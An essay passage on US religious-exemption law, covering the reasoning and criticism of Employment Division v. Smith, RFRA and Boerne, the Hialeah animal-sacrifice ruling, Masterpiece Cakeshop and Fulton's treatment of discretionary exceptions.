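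McConnell strongly criticized these distinctions. The Court had said in *Yoder* that parents had no right to ignore the attendance law for non-religious reasons, and under *Smith* religious grounds alone would not exempt them either, so it is hard to see how two claims that each fail could succeed together. Individual assessment is also a large part of any criminal trial. McConnell noted that Scalia relied on a 1940 flag-salute ruling without mentioning that the Court had reversed itself three years later. Fourteen months before *Smith*, Scalia had written that the Court's precedents required religious exemptions. Even William Marshall, a law professor who defended the rule in 1991, said that the opinion's use of precedent "borders on fiction".

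The case was also an odd one in which to make new law. Oregon had not prosecuted Smith or Black, and its supreme court had said that the illegality of peyote did not affect their eligibility for benefits. Neither side had asked the justices to abandon the old test, which Oregon's lawyers had accepted in their brief.

None of this shows that the rule is a bad one. Scalia's argument for it, as distinct from his reading of the cases, goes roughly like this:

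1. If believers could demand an exemption from every general law that lacked a compelling purpose, each person's duty to obey would depend on that person's beliefs.
2. Judges could keep such a right within bounds only by deciding how central a practice is to a religion, and they have no proper way to decide that.
3. Legislatures can grant exemptions themselves, and often do.
4. Small religions will do worse than large ones in legislatures, but a democracy has to accept this.

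He concluded that the Constitution does not require exemptions from neutral, generally applicable laws.

### Whether exemptions would lead to anarchy

Scalia took up Chief Justice Waite's warning from *Reynolds*. He thought a society that seriously applied the old test would be "courting anarchy", and that the danger would grow with the variety of its people's beliefs. He listed laws that believers might try to escape, including conscription, taxes, compulsory vaccination, child neglect laws and traffic laws. If he was right about variety, exemptions would be especially dangerous in a settlement between value systems with almost nothing in common.

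Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted for Oregon but rejected Scalia's rule. In her concurrence, she pointed out that Smith and Black were asking Oregon to justify refusing them an exception, not claiming to be above the law. Believers who lose that argument have to obey like everyone else. She thought Scalia's own examples showed courts striking "sensible balances" between religion and the public good. Scalia replied that the balances were sensible only because the courts had applied the general law every time. This answer was effective because O'Connor was citing a long run of defeats for believers as evidence that the test worked.

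McConnell offered his own list of things that might happen without exemptions. Laws against sex discrimination might force the Catholic Church to hire female priests, prisons might stop serving kosher food, and public hospitals might dismiss Catholic doctors who would not perform abortions. He argued that this list was more worrying than the other, because a court can turn down an outrageous request for an exemption, but a believer whom the courts will not hear can only go back to the legislature that passed the law.

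McConnell also proposed a limit to keep exemptions from making laws ineffective. Many early state constitutions protected worship as long as it did not threaten public peace or safety. He concluded that government may restrict religious practice to protect other people, but not to protect believers themselves unless they are children. Under this rule, a sect whose members wanted to work for nothing could ignore the minimum wage, although the Supreme Court had unanimously ruled otherwise in 1985, but a church could not claim a right to pollute a river.

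The limit is attractive, and Locke would have recognised much of it, but it depends on a clear idea of harm to outsiders. McConnell's most difficult case was Bob Jones University, which lost its tax exemption because it forbade interracial dating among its students. He would have let it keep the exemption, since the rule bound only people who had chosen to join. Someone who thinks the ban helped sustain racism throughout the country will count many more victims. Scott Alexander's islanders also struggled to decide which harms should count.

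### Weighing a sacrament

A judge who grants exemptions has to compare the government's reasons with the loss to the believer. Scalia thought judges could not do this without ranking religious practices, and asked what principle could "contradict a believer's assertion that a particular act is 'central'" to a faith. If judges refused to rank practices, he argued, they would have to demand as strong a reason for banning rice-throwing at church weddings as for banning the weddings themselves.

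O'Connor agreed that judges should not decide what is central to a religion. She thought they could still decide whether a belief was sincere and whether a law burdened it, though she admitted that the distinction was subtle. Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented with two colleagues, wanted judges to consider the "severe impact" of a ban on a minority religion. Members of the Native American Church believe that peyote embodies their deity, and they cannot hold their main ritual without it. Scalia answered that asking how much a believer would lose is the same as asking how much the practice matters. He seems to be right, as the history of Mormon polygamy suggests.

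Judges may sometimes have reason to ask how much a religious practice matters. McConnell argued that a court that looks into a religion is trying to understand a claim, not judging whether the doctrine is true or defining it for anyone else, and that its mistakes have no authority outside the courtroom. Judges already make comparable decisions about speech. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which concerned a man who burned his draft card, a law that restricts expression incidentally must serve an important interest and restrict no more expression than it needs to.

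The opinions in *Smith* are a useful test of how well judges can do this, because O'Connor and Blackmun applied the same standard to the same sacrament and disagreed. O'Connor described Oregon's interest as preventing the harm that controlled drugs do, and found that it required a uniform ban, though she called the question close. Blackmun insisted on asking what Oregon would gain by refusing this one exception. He found very little:

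- Oregon had never prosecuted Smith or Black, and had offered no evidence that ritual peyote use had harmed anyone.
- Peyote tastes so bitter that few people take it for fun. Federal authorities had seized 19.4 pounds of it between 1980 and 1987, compared with over 15 million pounds of marijuana.
- The church forbade its members to use peyote outside the ritual, and also told them to avoid alcohol.
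- The federal government and 23 states already allowed religious use, and a flood of other exemptions had not followed.

Blackmun had much better factual evidence and framed the question more fairly, since almost any law looks compelling if a judge weighs its whole purpose against one person's ritual. But O'Connor, an experienced judge who wanted the test to survive, still reached a different answer from his by describing the interest more broadly. Their disagreement is the strongest support in the case for Scalia's worry about discretion.

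McConnell suggested that courts might reduce it by asking whether the government would impose a burden of this size on the majority to achieve the same purpose. He wanted courts to give small religions the same consideration that large ones get from legislatures. His example was *People v. Philips*, an early New York case in which a court excused a Catholic priest from revealing what he had heard in confession. The judges, addressing a mostly Protestant public, asked whether a law that stopped a Protestant sacrament would be constitutional, and said everyone would answer that it would not.

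Marshall doubted that judges would be so imaginative. He argued that they are more likely to think a belief insincere or not religious when it seems bizarre to them, so exemptions would tend to go to religions they already understood. Another critic, Mark Tushnet, complained that Christians sometimes won at the Supreme Court but non-Christians never did. McConnell answered that Christians almost never won either. He added that judges could be quicker to believe the Amish or Hare Krishnas than ordinary-looking people with unusual convictions. There were too few victories to show whether judges favored familiar religions.

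### Exemptions from legislatures

Scalia expected a society that valued religious freedom to protect it by legislation, and named Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico as states that had exempted peyote. He conceded that small religions would be at a disadvantage, but called this an "unavoidable consequence of democratic government". O'Connor replied that the First Amendment was adopted precisely to protect people whose religion the majority does not share. She also thought that few states would be naive enough to ban a religious practice by name, so a rule that barred only such laws would rarely help anyone.

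The critics' best example is the exemption for sacramental wine that Congress made when it banned alcohol during Prohibition. Blackmun thought that however important Prohibition was, the government could never have claimed an interest strong enough to stop Catholics from taking communion. Majorities seldom ban their own sacraments, and if a bill would do so by accident, someone points it out before the vote. McConnell called this selective sensitivity. Legislators who don't hate a small religion may still ban its sacraments because they have never met one of its members.

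The law professor Douglas Laycock used communion wine to show that neutrality can mean two things. Exempting communion wine from a ban on alcohol is not neutral in form, because the exemption singles out religion. But a ban without the exemption is not neutral in its effects, because it gives Catholics a strong reason to stop taking communion.

McConnell's other example came from Pennsylvania in 1793, when courts sat on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A court fined Jonas Phillips, a Jewish witness, £10 for refusing to be sworn on his Sabbath, and lifted the fine only when the party that had called him waived his testimony. The court calendar applied to everyone, and the judges had probably not chosen it to burden Jews. But they had arranged it around the Christian day of rest, and an exemption would have put Phillips in the same position as Christians.

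McConnell accepted that the difference in treatment might not have been prejudice, since peyote might really have been more dangerous than wine. But he thought the only way to find out was to look hard at the government's purpose and at how well the ban served it, which is roughly what strict scrutiny does. On this view, the old test helped expose unfair laws as well as excusing believers from fair ones. A judge who reviewed the cap on uninhabited structures under *Smith* would ask whether the delegates had aimed it at shrine-building. If nothing showed that they had, the judge could accept "wasted matter" as a reason without checking whether the shrines wasted matter.

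Duncan (2001) reports that Laycock warned of religious persecution if courts gave *Smith* its usual reading, and that he meant the word "quite literally". That was probably too pessimistic about legislatures, at least on peyote. Oregon gave religious users a defence in 1991, and in 1994 Congress protected ceremonial peyote use by members of recognised tribes nationwide. Scalia's prediction of legislative protection came true within four years, and his critics should give him credit for it. But these laws followed a famous defeat and a national campaign, and many small religions will never have either. The 1994 law also did not cover Galen Black, who was not Native American.

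Marshall objected to the critics on different grounds. He argued that a court favours religion if it excuses a believer from a law but not someone with an equally serious secular objection. Yoder could keep his children out of school for religious reasons, but a follower of Thoreau could not have done so for philosophical ones. McConnell answered that the First Amendment singles out religion. That may well settle the question for an American judge, but it is much less help to someone who is dividing resources between value systems that are not all religious and has no text that puts some of them first.

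### What the founders expected

Scalia often argued that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning, yet his opinion in *Smith* hardly mentioned the founding era, which surprised McConnell. McConnell acknowledged that some of the history supported Scalia, but judged the evidence for exemptions more substantial. The clause forbids laws "prohibiting" free exercise, and in ordinary speech a law can prohibit something its drafters never considered. For example, a residential zoning rule prohibits an ice cream shop even if nobody on the zoning commission was thinking of ice cream.

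His main historical evidence was the state constitutions. Nine had a limit like the one in Georgia's 1777 constitution, which guaranteed free exercise "provided it be not repugnant to the peace and safety of the State". He argued that such a limit would have been unnecessary if believers always had to obey valid laws. Colonies and states had also excused religious objectors from swearing oaths and serving in the militia.

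McConnell also presented the evidence against his view. Locke had opposed exemptions, Thomas Jefferson apparently agreed, and in the early nineteenth century the highest courts of Pennsylvania and South Carolina read their state constitutions as not requiring them. Legislatures had granted the exemptions from oaths and military service, and *Smith* allows legislatures to do so. McConnell replied that judges did not yet strike down laws, so only legislatures could protect a constitutional right. He admitted that this type of evidence was ambiguous.

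The legal historian Philip Hamburger answered McConnell in 1992, arguing that most religious dissenters of the period wanted the government to stop penalising and privileging religions, and were not asking for a right to disobey general laws. He also thought that McConnell had misread the state constitutions, because lawyers at the time used "peace" so broadly that any breach of the law could count as a breach of the peace. Scalia made the same point when he returned to the history in 1997. More recently, an essay in the online journal Public Discourse called *Sherbert* an "ahistorical innovation of the Warren Court" and objected that a critic of *Smith* had relied on McConnell alone for the history.

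If "peace" is read so broadly that every crime disturbs it, a legislature could make it a crime to attend Mass and then say that Catholics who attended had lost their protection. Hamburger is more convincing about what dissenters were asking for than about what "peace" meant. The history probably cannot settle the question, because legislators in a mostly Protestant country wrote laws that seldom conflicted with Protestant consciences, and people had little occasion to say what should happen when a law did.

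### Congress restores the old test, for a time

*Smith* was unpopular with both religious and civil liberties groups. In 1993 Congress almost unanimously passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. The Act bars the government from substantially burdening a person's religious exercise, even through a general rule, unless it shows that burdening that person is the least restrictive way to further a compelling interest. This test was a stronger form of the *Sherbert* test, and it adopted Blackmun's approach by requiring the government to justify applying the rule to the particular person.

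The Act originally bound the states as well. When the city of Boerne, Texas, refused to let a Catholic parish enlarge its church in a historic district, the archbishop sued under the Act. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress may enforce constitutional rights against the states but may not change what those rights mean. The Act exceeded that power because it demanded much more of states than the Court thought the Free Exercise Clause did. Teaching American History's edition of *Smith* describes the ruling as a defence of the Court's own authority to interpret the First Amendment. The Federalist Society's *The RFRA Decision* attacks the ruling, warning that safety officials who insisted on hard hats could now exclude practising Sikhs and Amish from the construction industry.

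The Act still binds the federal government, and many states have passed their own versions. Their record offers a test of Scalia's prediction of anarchy. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a small church with Brazilian roots wanted to import a hallucinogenic tea for communion. Government lawyers argued, as Oregon's had, that drug laws need uniform enforcement. The justices unanimously ruled for the church at that stage of the case, partly because the federal government had allowed religious peyote use for 35 years without the drug laws collapsing. Lori Windham, a lawyer for the Colorado preschools, wrote that the Act and its state versions had produced careful decisions in which believers "sometimes win and sometimes lose." Her letter is quoted in *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

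This is good evidence that exemptions do not bring anarchy to a country like the United States, but weaker evidence that judges should find them in the Constitution. If a court reads one of these acts too generously, the legislature can amend it, but only a later court or a constitutional amendment can correct a constitutional ruling. Some exemptions also heavily burden other people. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Court used the federal Act to excuse some companies with religious owners from paying for certain contraceptives in their employees' health insurance. The four dissenters objected that employees might bear the cost of their employers' beliefs.

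### What would replace *Smith*

The justices came closest to overruling *Smith* in *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), which a Catholic foster care agency won on the narrower ground that the city's rule was not generally applicable. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but wanted to overrule *Smith*. He argued from the constitutional text and the founding era, and pointed out that under *Smith* a ban on alcohol with no exception for communion would be constitutional. He would have restored the older test, which applied strict scrutiny to any law that substantially burdens religion.

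Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and for the most part by Justice Stephen Breyer, was more hesitant. She found the historical record unclear but thought the arguments from text and structure went against *Smith*. She found it hard to see why free exercise, alone among the First Amendment's freedoms, should protect people only from discrimination. But she doubted that the Court should replace one categorical rule with another. The Court's approach to speech and assembly was more nuanced, and she wanted to know whether it would treat institutions differently from individuals, whether indirect burdens should count for less than direct ones, and whether believers who had lost cases before *Smith* would now win them.

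The cases before 1990 do not resolve Barrett's difficult questions, because the Court spoke of compelling interests but usually ruled for the government. If judges took Alito's test literally, they might have to excuse believers from many ordinary taxes and safety rules; otherwise, the test could again become strict in name only. McConnell had already argued in 1990 that "compelling" was the wrong word. He preferred James Madison's standard, under which religion is free where it "does not trespass on private rights or the public peace". That standard would be harder for a government to meet than *Smith* but easier than strict scrutiny. It may be the kind of answer Barrett wanted, though judges would still have to agree on what counts as a trespass.

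In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the case about storybooks in Maryland schools, the Court strengthened *Yoder* without overruling *Smith*. Alito, this time writing for the majority, held that the lessons posed the same kind of danger to the parents' religious upbringing of their children as high school had posed to the Amish, and that such a burden calls for strict scrutiny even of a neutral rule. He focused on what the rule did to the family, which gave *Yoder* a sounder basis than Scalia's "hybrid" of two rights. He also denied that *Yoder* was a special favour to the Amish. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that merely exposing children to ideas their parents dislike does not burden religion, and that schools could not cope with the objections that would follow.

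*Mahmoud* is a large exception, but it may not apply far beyond the upbringing of children. Smith and Black would probably still lose, although banning a church's main sacrament seems at least as serious a burden as reading storybooks in class. If the Court tests some neutral rules by how heavily they burden religion, it will have to explain why it does not test others the same way.

*Smith* was still the general rule in early December 2026, and the justices had declined that April to reconsider it. A Volokh Conspiracy post counted only three votes for overruling it. According to the post, Kavanaugh had hinted that the Court's other recent rulings made overruling it unnecessary, and Barrett probably thought the decision sound enough to keep. The guess about Barrett is hard to square with her criticism of *Smith* in *Fulton*, but she may dislike the rule and still keep it because she has not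 seen a better one.

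## How the Hialeah case identified a law aimed at one religion

*Smith* left believers one protection, against laws that ban an act because people do it for religious reasons. Justice O'Connor had expected it to help almost nobody. Three years later, in *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case of a Florida city that had come very close to openly banning a religious practice. The ruling is probably the fullest attempt by any court to work out whether a rule about conduct is aimed at a creed.

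### A church, an emergency meeting and four ordinances

Santeria began in nineteenth-century Cuba, where enslaved Yoruba people from West Africa combined their own religion with Catholicism. Its followers worship spirits called orishas, who are powerful but not immortal and need animal sacrifices to survive. Worshippers sacrifice chickens, doves, goats, turtles and other animals at births, marriages and deaths, and to cure the sick. They kill each animal by cutting the arteries in its neck, and usually cook and eat it afterwards. South Florida had at least 50,000 followers, but they seldom worshipped openly, because Cuba had persecuted them.

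In April 1987 the Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye leased land in Hialeah, a suburb of Miami, and announced plans for a house of worship, a school, a cultural centre and a museum. Its priest, Ernesto Pichardo, wanted to bring the religion into the open, including its animal sacrifices. Many residents were upset, and the city council held an emergency public session on June 9. The council passed a resolution noting residents' concern that "certain religions" might do things "inconsistent with public morals, peace or safety", and an ordinance that copied Florida's animal cruelty law.

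The council wanted to go further, but a city could not make cruelty rules that conflicted with state law. The city attorney asked the Florida Attorney General whether Florida already banned religious sacrifice. The Attorney General replied that it did, because killing an animal in a ritual for any purpose other than food was not "necessary". The council then announced that it would prosecute anyone who sacrificed animals, and in September it passed three more ordinances. Every vote was unanimous. Offenders faced up to 60 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both.

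| Ordinance | What it forbade | What stayed lawful |
|---|---|---|
| 87-40 | Killing any animal "unnecessarily or cruelly" | Hunting, fishing, slaughter for food, pest control and euthanasia, none of which the city considered unnecessary |
| 87-52 | Keeping or killing an animal for food, for anyone who kills animals in "any type of ritual" | Killing for food without a ritual, and licensed slaughter of animals raised for food, which seems to have included kosher slaughter |
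| 87-71 | Sacrificing an animal, which meant killing it unnecessarily in a ritual that was not mainly for food | Any killing outside a ritual, and kosher slaughter, because it is mainly for food |
| 87-72 | Killing animals for food outside slaughterhouse zones | Slaughter for sale of small numbers of pigs or cattle each week |

The church sued, and after a nine-day trial a federal judge ruled for the city. The judge accepted that the ordinances were not religiously neutral and that the church's arrival had prompted them, but found that the council wanted to end animal sacrifice regardless of why people practiced it, and that public health and animal welfare gave it compelling reasons to do so. An appeals court upheld the ruling in a single paragraph. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the main opinion.

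### The wording and the "religious gerrymander"

Kennedy began with the text, where the words "sacrifice" and "ritual" suggested a religious target. He did not think they proved it, because both also have secular uses. The June resolution was more revealing, since nobody could name any religion but Santeria that the council might have had in mind. The city's lawyers wanted the inquiry to end with the text, but Kennedy refused because the Free Exercise Clause covers hostility that is "masked as well as overt", and careful drafters can keep hostility out of the text.

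Kennedy then asked who would be breaking the law. In Ordinance 87-71, for example, the word "ritual" excludes hunters, anglers, exterminators and vets, and the phrase about food excludes kosher butchers. Of the people who kill animals in Hialeah, that leaves hardly anyone except Santeria worshippers. Kennedy called this a "religious gerrymander", a phrase from a 1970 opinion by Justice Harlan. A gerrymander is an electoral district whose boundaries politicians have drawn to include some voters and exclude others, and Hialeah had done much the same with definitions and exemptions.

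The cruelty ordinance was harder to fault because it punished "whoever" killed an animal unnecessarily, and the city called it the epitome of a neutral rule. Kennedy found the bias in how officials applied the word "unnecessarily". A Florida court had held that using live rabbits to train greyhounds was not unnecessary. The attorney general had defined an unnecessary killing as one with no useful motive and no benefit to the killer. But people who believe that the orishas will die without sacrifices have a useful motive, and an official can deny this only by assuming that they are wrong about the orishas. Douglas Laycock, the law professor who had warned of persecution after *Smith*, argued the church's case. He told the justices that the city could prove sacrifice unnecessary only by proving that Santeria was "a false religion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Hears Arguments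 in Animal Sacrifice Ban Case*.

Kennedy warned that a law's heavy effect on one religion does not always show that lawmakers were targeting it, since they may have been dealing with a real harm. He cited *Reynolds* and *Davis v. Beason* as examples. *Davis* was a poor choice because Idaho's oath took the vote even from Mormons who had never practised polygamy, which looks like a religious gerrymander by Kennedy's own method.

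### Comparing the bans with their stated aims

The city said it wanted to protect public health and prevent cruelty to animals. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the city estimated that people slaughtered as many as 10,000 animals a year in areas not zoned for it. Kennedy accepted both aims as legitimate and compared them with what the ordinances covered.

The ordinances were over-inclusive because they banned even sacrifices that neither left carcasses in public places nor caused painful deaths. The city's lawyer conceded that a Santeria sacrifice would be a crime even in a licensed and inspected slaughterhouse. The council could have addressed the first harm by regulating the disposal of all organic waste, and the second by regulating methods of killing. The trial judge had thought that such narrow rules would be unenforceable against a secretive religion. Kennedy found it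 hard to see how the city could stop killings in private if it could not stop people from dumping the remains in public.

They were also under-inclusive, because they ignored other people who did the same harm:

- On cruelty, residents could fish, poison pests in their yards and use live animals to hunt wild hogs. State law also allowed painful experiments for medical science.
- On waste, hunters could bring their kills home, and the city did not regulate what they did with the remains. Witnesses at the trial had testified that badly handled restaurant garbage was just as hazardous, but the ordinances did not cover restaurants.
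- On uninspected meat, hunters and anglers could eat what they caught, and people who raised animals could serve them to their families and guests.

The city answered that the importance of killing for food was "self-evident", that pest control was "obviously justified" and that putting down unwanted animals "makes sense". Kennedy replied that these assertions did not explain why religion alone should bear the burden. Quoting Scalia from an earlier case, he described the ordinances as a ban that society would impose on Santeria worshippers "but not upon itself".

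Kennedy's comparison is better than Locke's. Locke asked whether people may do the same act for secular reasons, a test that fails when only one sect wants to do it. Kennedy compared sacrifice with any activity that caused the same harm, including throwing out restaurant garbage, so his test works even then. A judge could examine the cap on uninhabited structures the same way, by asking whether the delegates let other holders waste as much matter on something else.

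The weakness in Kennedy's reasoning is that he counted only harms. The city's answer was poorly argued but not absurd, since most people think that feeding a family or getting rid of rats is more valuable than feeding an orisha, and legislatures rank purposes all the time. Judges who refuse to rank them stay out of theology, but they have reason to suspect any law that tolerates a harm for the sake of some benefit. Kennedy acknowledged that all laws are selective to some extent, but he declined to define how much selectivity is too much because these ordinances fell "well below the minimum standard". Rothschild (2025) writes that the rule against unequal treatment took three decades after *Smith* to become precise, and that most of that development concerned exemptions.

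Over-inclusiveness alone is weak evidence of hostility, because cautious lawmakers often write broad bans that are easy to enforce. Under-inclusiveness can also be innocent, since a council may not want a fight with hunters. The two together are much harder to explain innocently. Concern for animals does not easily explain why Hialeah banned sacrifice even in an inspected slaughterhouse but allowed people to hunt hogs for sport.

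Because the ordinances were neither neutral nor generally applicable, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which they failed because of the same facts. Kennedy wrote that an interest cannot be compelling if the government leaves other serious damage to it unrestricted. Justice Blackmun considered this second step unnecessary because he thought a law that targets religion fails automatically.

### The dispute over motives

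In another section, Kennedy asked whether the council members had acted "because of" the harm to Santeria or merely "in spite of" it. The distinction comes from *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans in Massachusetts although over 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. Kennedy looked for evidence in the background to the council's decision, the order of events and what officials had said at the time.

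The city claimed that sacrifices had caused significant problems before the church announced its plans, but the council did nothing about them until a few weeks after the announcement. At the June meeting, the crowd taunted Pichardo and applauded when a councilman said that Cuba had jailed people for practising Santeria. Another councilman said that the Bible allowed sacrifice only for food. The council president asked, "What can we do to prevent the Church from opening?" The police chaplain called the religion "an abomination to the Lord".

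Only Justice John Paul Stevens joined this section, but the vote makes opposition to it look stronger than it was. Justices Souter, Blackmun and O'Connor declined to join much larger parts of the opinion because they doubted or rejected *Smith*. Justices White and Thomas gave no reason for not joining the section. Only Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, argued against it.

Scalia thought it "virtually impossible" to find the single motive of a body with many members. This is less persuasive for Hialeah than for a large legislature, because the city council's vote was unanimous and several members stated their views openly. He could have added that a test based on remarks rewards lawmakers who keep their prejudices to themselves.

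Scalia's other argument was that the First Amendment forbids laws "prohibiting the free exercise" of religion, so courts should consider a law's effect and not the "evil motives" of lawmakers. This is hard to reconcile with his own opinion in *Smith*. Oregon's peyote ban prohibited the main ritual of the Native American Church, just as Hialeah's ordinances prohibited sacrifice, and he upheld it. Souter pointed out that the clause does not distinguish between laws that aim to prohibit religious exercise and laws that do so incidentally. Scalia seems to have been concerned mainly with whether a law's design singles out a religious practice. He could see that in the ordinances without reading the council's minutes, and he joined the rest of Kennedy's opinion.

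### A hostile council, a kind one and a tax on yarmulkes

Scalia imagined a city council that set out to suppress Santeria but ineptly passed ordinances that failed to do so. He saw no violation, and this is an easy case because the worshippers lose nothing. It would be much harder to judge an even-handed law that a hostile council passed and that did suppress the religion.

Ordinance 87-72, the slaughterhouse rule, came close to treating religious and non-religious killing alike. Kennedy acknowledged that it seemed to cover a good deal of non-religious killing and was not too broad, although he faulted its exemption for small pig and cattle businesses. He struck it down as part of the set of ordinances the council passed in response to the church, without deciding whether it could have survived alone. If the council had passed only this ordinance, without the exemption, Scalia would presumably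 have upheld it whatever the members had said, but Kennedy and Stevens might not have.

Scalia's position is more attractive when an even-handed law also burdens the majority, because even a hostile council will hesitate to ban what its own voters enjoy. The cap on uninhabited structures doesn't burden the other delegates. They could also ban any equally wasteful project that none of them wanted, which would leave a judge with no similar project that the law still allowed. A recording of the delegates plotting against the shrine-builders might then be the only proof of a disguised exclusion, but Scalia would not have considered it, and delegates this careful would probably not have let anyone record them.

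Scalia also imagined a council with no motive except an "ardent desire to prevent cruelty to animals", and thought this might have been true of Hialeah's. He would still have struck down its ordinances, because they singled out a religious practice. Scalia was probably right, although reformers could object that they have to start somewhere, and that the first complaints they heard happened to be about sacrifices. The worshippers lose just as much whatever the council's motive, and a well-meaning council can extend its rule to hunters or write a narrower one without anybody having to call its members bigots.

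Lower courts disagreed about this for years. Temchenko (2019) found that some federal appeals courts ignored a law's exemptions unless there was evidence of discriminatory intent, while others applied strict scrutiny to any law with a single secular exemption. The Supreme Court has since sided with religious objectors in several cases without finding such intent. Reyes contrasts these rulings with the Court's much stricter approach to claims of racial discrimination in *Religious Liberty, Racial Justice, and Discriminatory Impacts*.

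The yarmulke example comes from Scalia's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bray v. Alexandria Clinic* (1993), issued five months before the Hialeah ruling. Abortion clinics had sued protesters who blocked their entrances. They sued under an 1871 law against conspiracies to deprive people of equal rights. The clinics had to prove hostility towards a class of people, and argued that opposition to abortion was hostility towards women. Scalia accepted that some activities are "such an irrational object of disfavor" that a court can presume an intent to harm the people who do them. "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews," he wrote. But he found "common and respectable reasons" for opposing abortion that had nothing to do with women as a class.

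The presumption therefore applies only when one group does all or most of the activity and there is no sensible reason to object to it. A judge can apply it without meeting minutes or a list of exemptions, which makes it useful against a law that is crude but formally equal, such as a yarmulke tax that applies to wearers of any religion. It would not have decided Hialeah, because many people with no view about Santeria object to killing animals. It would not help the shrine-builders much either, because a delegate might sensibly want to save matter. Groups with different ultimate aims would also disagree about which reasons are sensible.

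*Masterpiece Cakeshop and the Effort to Rewrite Smith and Its Progeny*, a 2017 post on the legal blog Take Care, contrasts the tax with a law that forbids businesses to discriminate by religion. Such a law may burden an Orthodox Jewish shopkeeper who feels bound not to take part in interfaith weddings, but it does not target Orthodox Jews. The title refers to a wedding cake dispute that had by then reached the Supreme Court.

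### Hostility in enforcement

In 2012 Jack Phillips, a Christian baker in Colorado, refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple, though he was willing to sell them other things, such as birthday cakes. State law forbade businesses to discriminate by sexual orientation. An administrative judge ruled for the couple, and the Colorado Civil Rights Commission and a state appeals court upheld the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed it by seven votes to two in *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018). Kennedy, who again wrote the main opinion, objected to the way the commission had treated Phillips, not to the law itself.

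Part of his evidence was that commissioners had, in public hearings, disparaged Phillips's faith as despicable and compared his appeal to religious freedom with defences of slavery and the Holocaust. None of their colleagues objected, and the state's lawyers did not disown the remarks in their briefs.

Kennedy also compared the case with three others, in which bakers had refused to make William Jack cakes with religious text and images that disapproved of same-sex marriage. The state sided with those bakers. Officials counted their willingness to sell Jack other products in their favor, but treated Phillips's similar willingness as irrelevant.

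Justice Elena Kagan joined the ruling but thought Colorado could have justified the different outcomes. The other bakers would not have made the cakes William Jack requested for anybody, whereas Phillips refused a gay couple a wedding cake he would have sold to a man and a woman. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that Phillips would not have sold anyone a cake celebrating a same-sex wedding. Which argument holds depends on whether the product was a wedding cake or a cake for a same-sex wedding, and the law did not specify which. The Hialeah case involved a similar dispute about whether animal sacrifice was like fishing.

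Kennedy used the same list of evidence as in his section on motives in 1993, this time with a majority behind him. But the ruling did not settle his argument with Scalia, who had died in 2016, about legislators' motives, because the commissioners were acting more like judges. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, draws this contrast between agencies and legislatures. A person is entitled to an unbiased tribunal, and a few officials' remarks about the person whose case they are hearing are fairly good evidence of how they decided it. A councilman's speech is weaker evidence of why everyone else voted for a law.

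Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the commission was only one of several bodies to consider the case, and that the administrative judge had ruled against Phillips before it did. The law professors Leslie Kendrick and Micah Schwartzman, whom Oleske (2025) quotes, argued that the Court's ruling "introduced various distortions" into the law on intentional discrimination. The title of their article, *The Etiquette of Animus*, suggests a worry that officials will learn to reach the same result more politely.

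The Court did not decide whether Phillips would have lost before a commission that showed no hostility to his religion. Kennedy wrote that religious objections generally do not let businesses refuse equal service under a neutral law, and that the state could not force a member of the clergy to perform a same-sex wedding. He left cases in between to "await further elaboration in the courts". In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court let a Christian web designer refuse to make sites for same-sex weddings. *Rights of First Refusal*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the Court relied on freedom of speech instead of religion.

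The Hialeah ruling also did not settle whether a church could get an exemption from a general law genuinely meant to protect animals from cruelty, a difficult case that Blackmun raised. Under *Smith* the church would probably lose. European courts have since ruled on slaughter laws that raise much the same problem for Jews and Muslims.

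## Exemptions as evidence that a rule is not general

In the Hialeah case, the exceptions for hunters, anglers and exterminators were part of the evidence that the council was targeting one religion. In two cases in 2021, the Supreme Court ruled against governments because of exceptions to their rules, without finding that anyone was hostile to religion. Philadelphia lost because an official had the power to waive its rule, and California lost because its rule treated some secular activities more leniently. Either feature can now mean that a rule is not generally applicable, and the government then has to satisfy strict scrutiny.

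### A waiver that nobody had used

Philadelphia hires private agencies to find foster homes for children. One of them, Catholic Social Services, would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents because of its beliefs about marriage. It had never turned such a couple away, but after a newspaper reported its policy in March 2018, the city stopped sending it children. The city's standard contract barred agencies from rejecting foster parents because of their sexual orientation, among other grounds, unless the commissioner of human services made an exception "in his/her sole discretion".

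In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), all nine justices sided with the agency, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them. Laycock and Berg (2021), in *Protecting Free Exercise under Smith and after Smith*, trace the reasoning to Scalia's explanation of *Sherbert*, which depended on officials judging people's individual reasons. Roberts held that Philadelphia's contract likewise invited officials to decide which reasons for breaking the rule "are worthy of solicitude", and that it did not matter whether they had ever granted an exception.

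The clause also counted against the city under strict scrutiny. Roberts accepted that the city had a weighty interest in treating foster parents and children equally, but the city had to justify refusing an exception to this agency, and he thought it could not do so while keeping exceptions available to others. The agency had also offered some evidence of hostility, including an official's remark that it should follow the attitudes of Pope Francis, but Roberts found it "more straightforward" to rely on the contract.

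As the American Constitution Society (2021) pointed out, the commissioner had never made such an exception, and the city denied that she had the authority to make one. Laycock and Berg defend letting an unused power decide the case. They argue that discretion lets officials ban a religious practice now without worrying that they will later have to ban a secular practice they like, whereas a fixed rule would commit them in advance.

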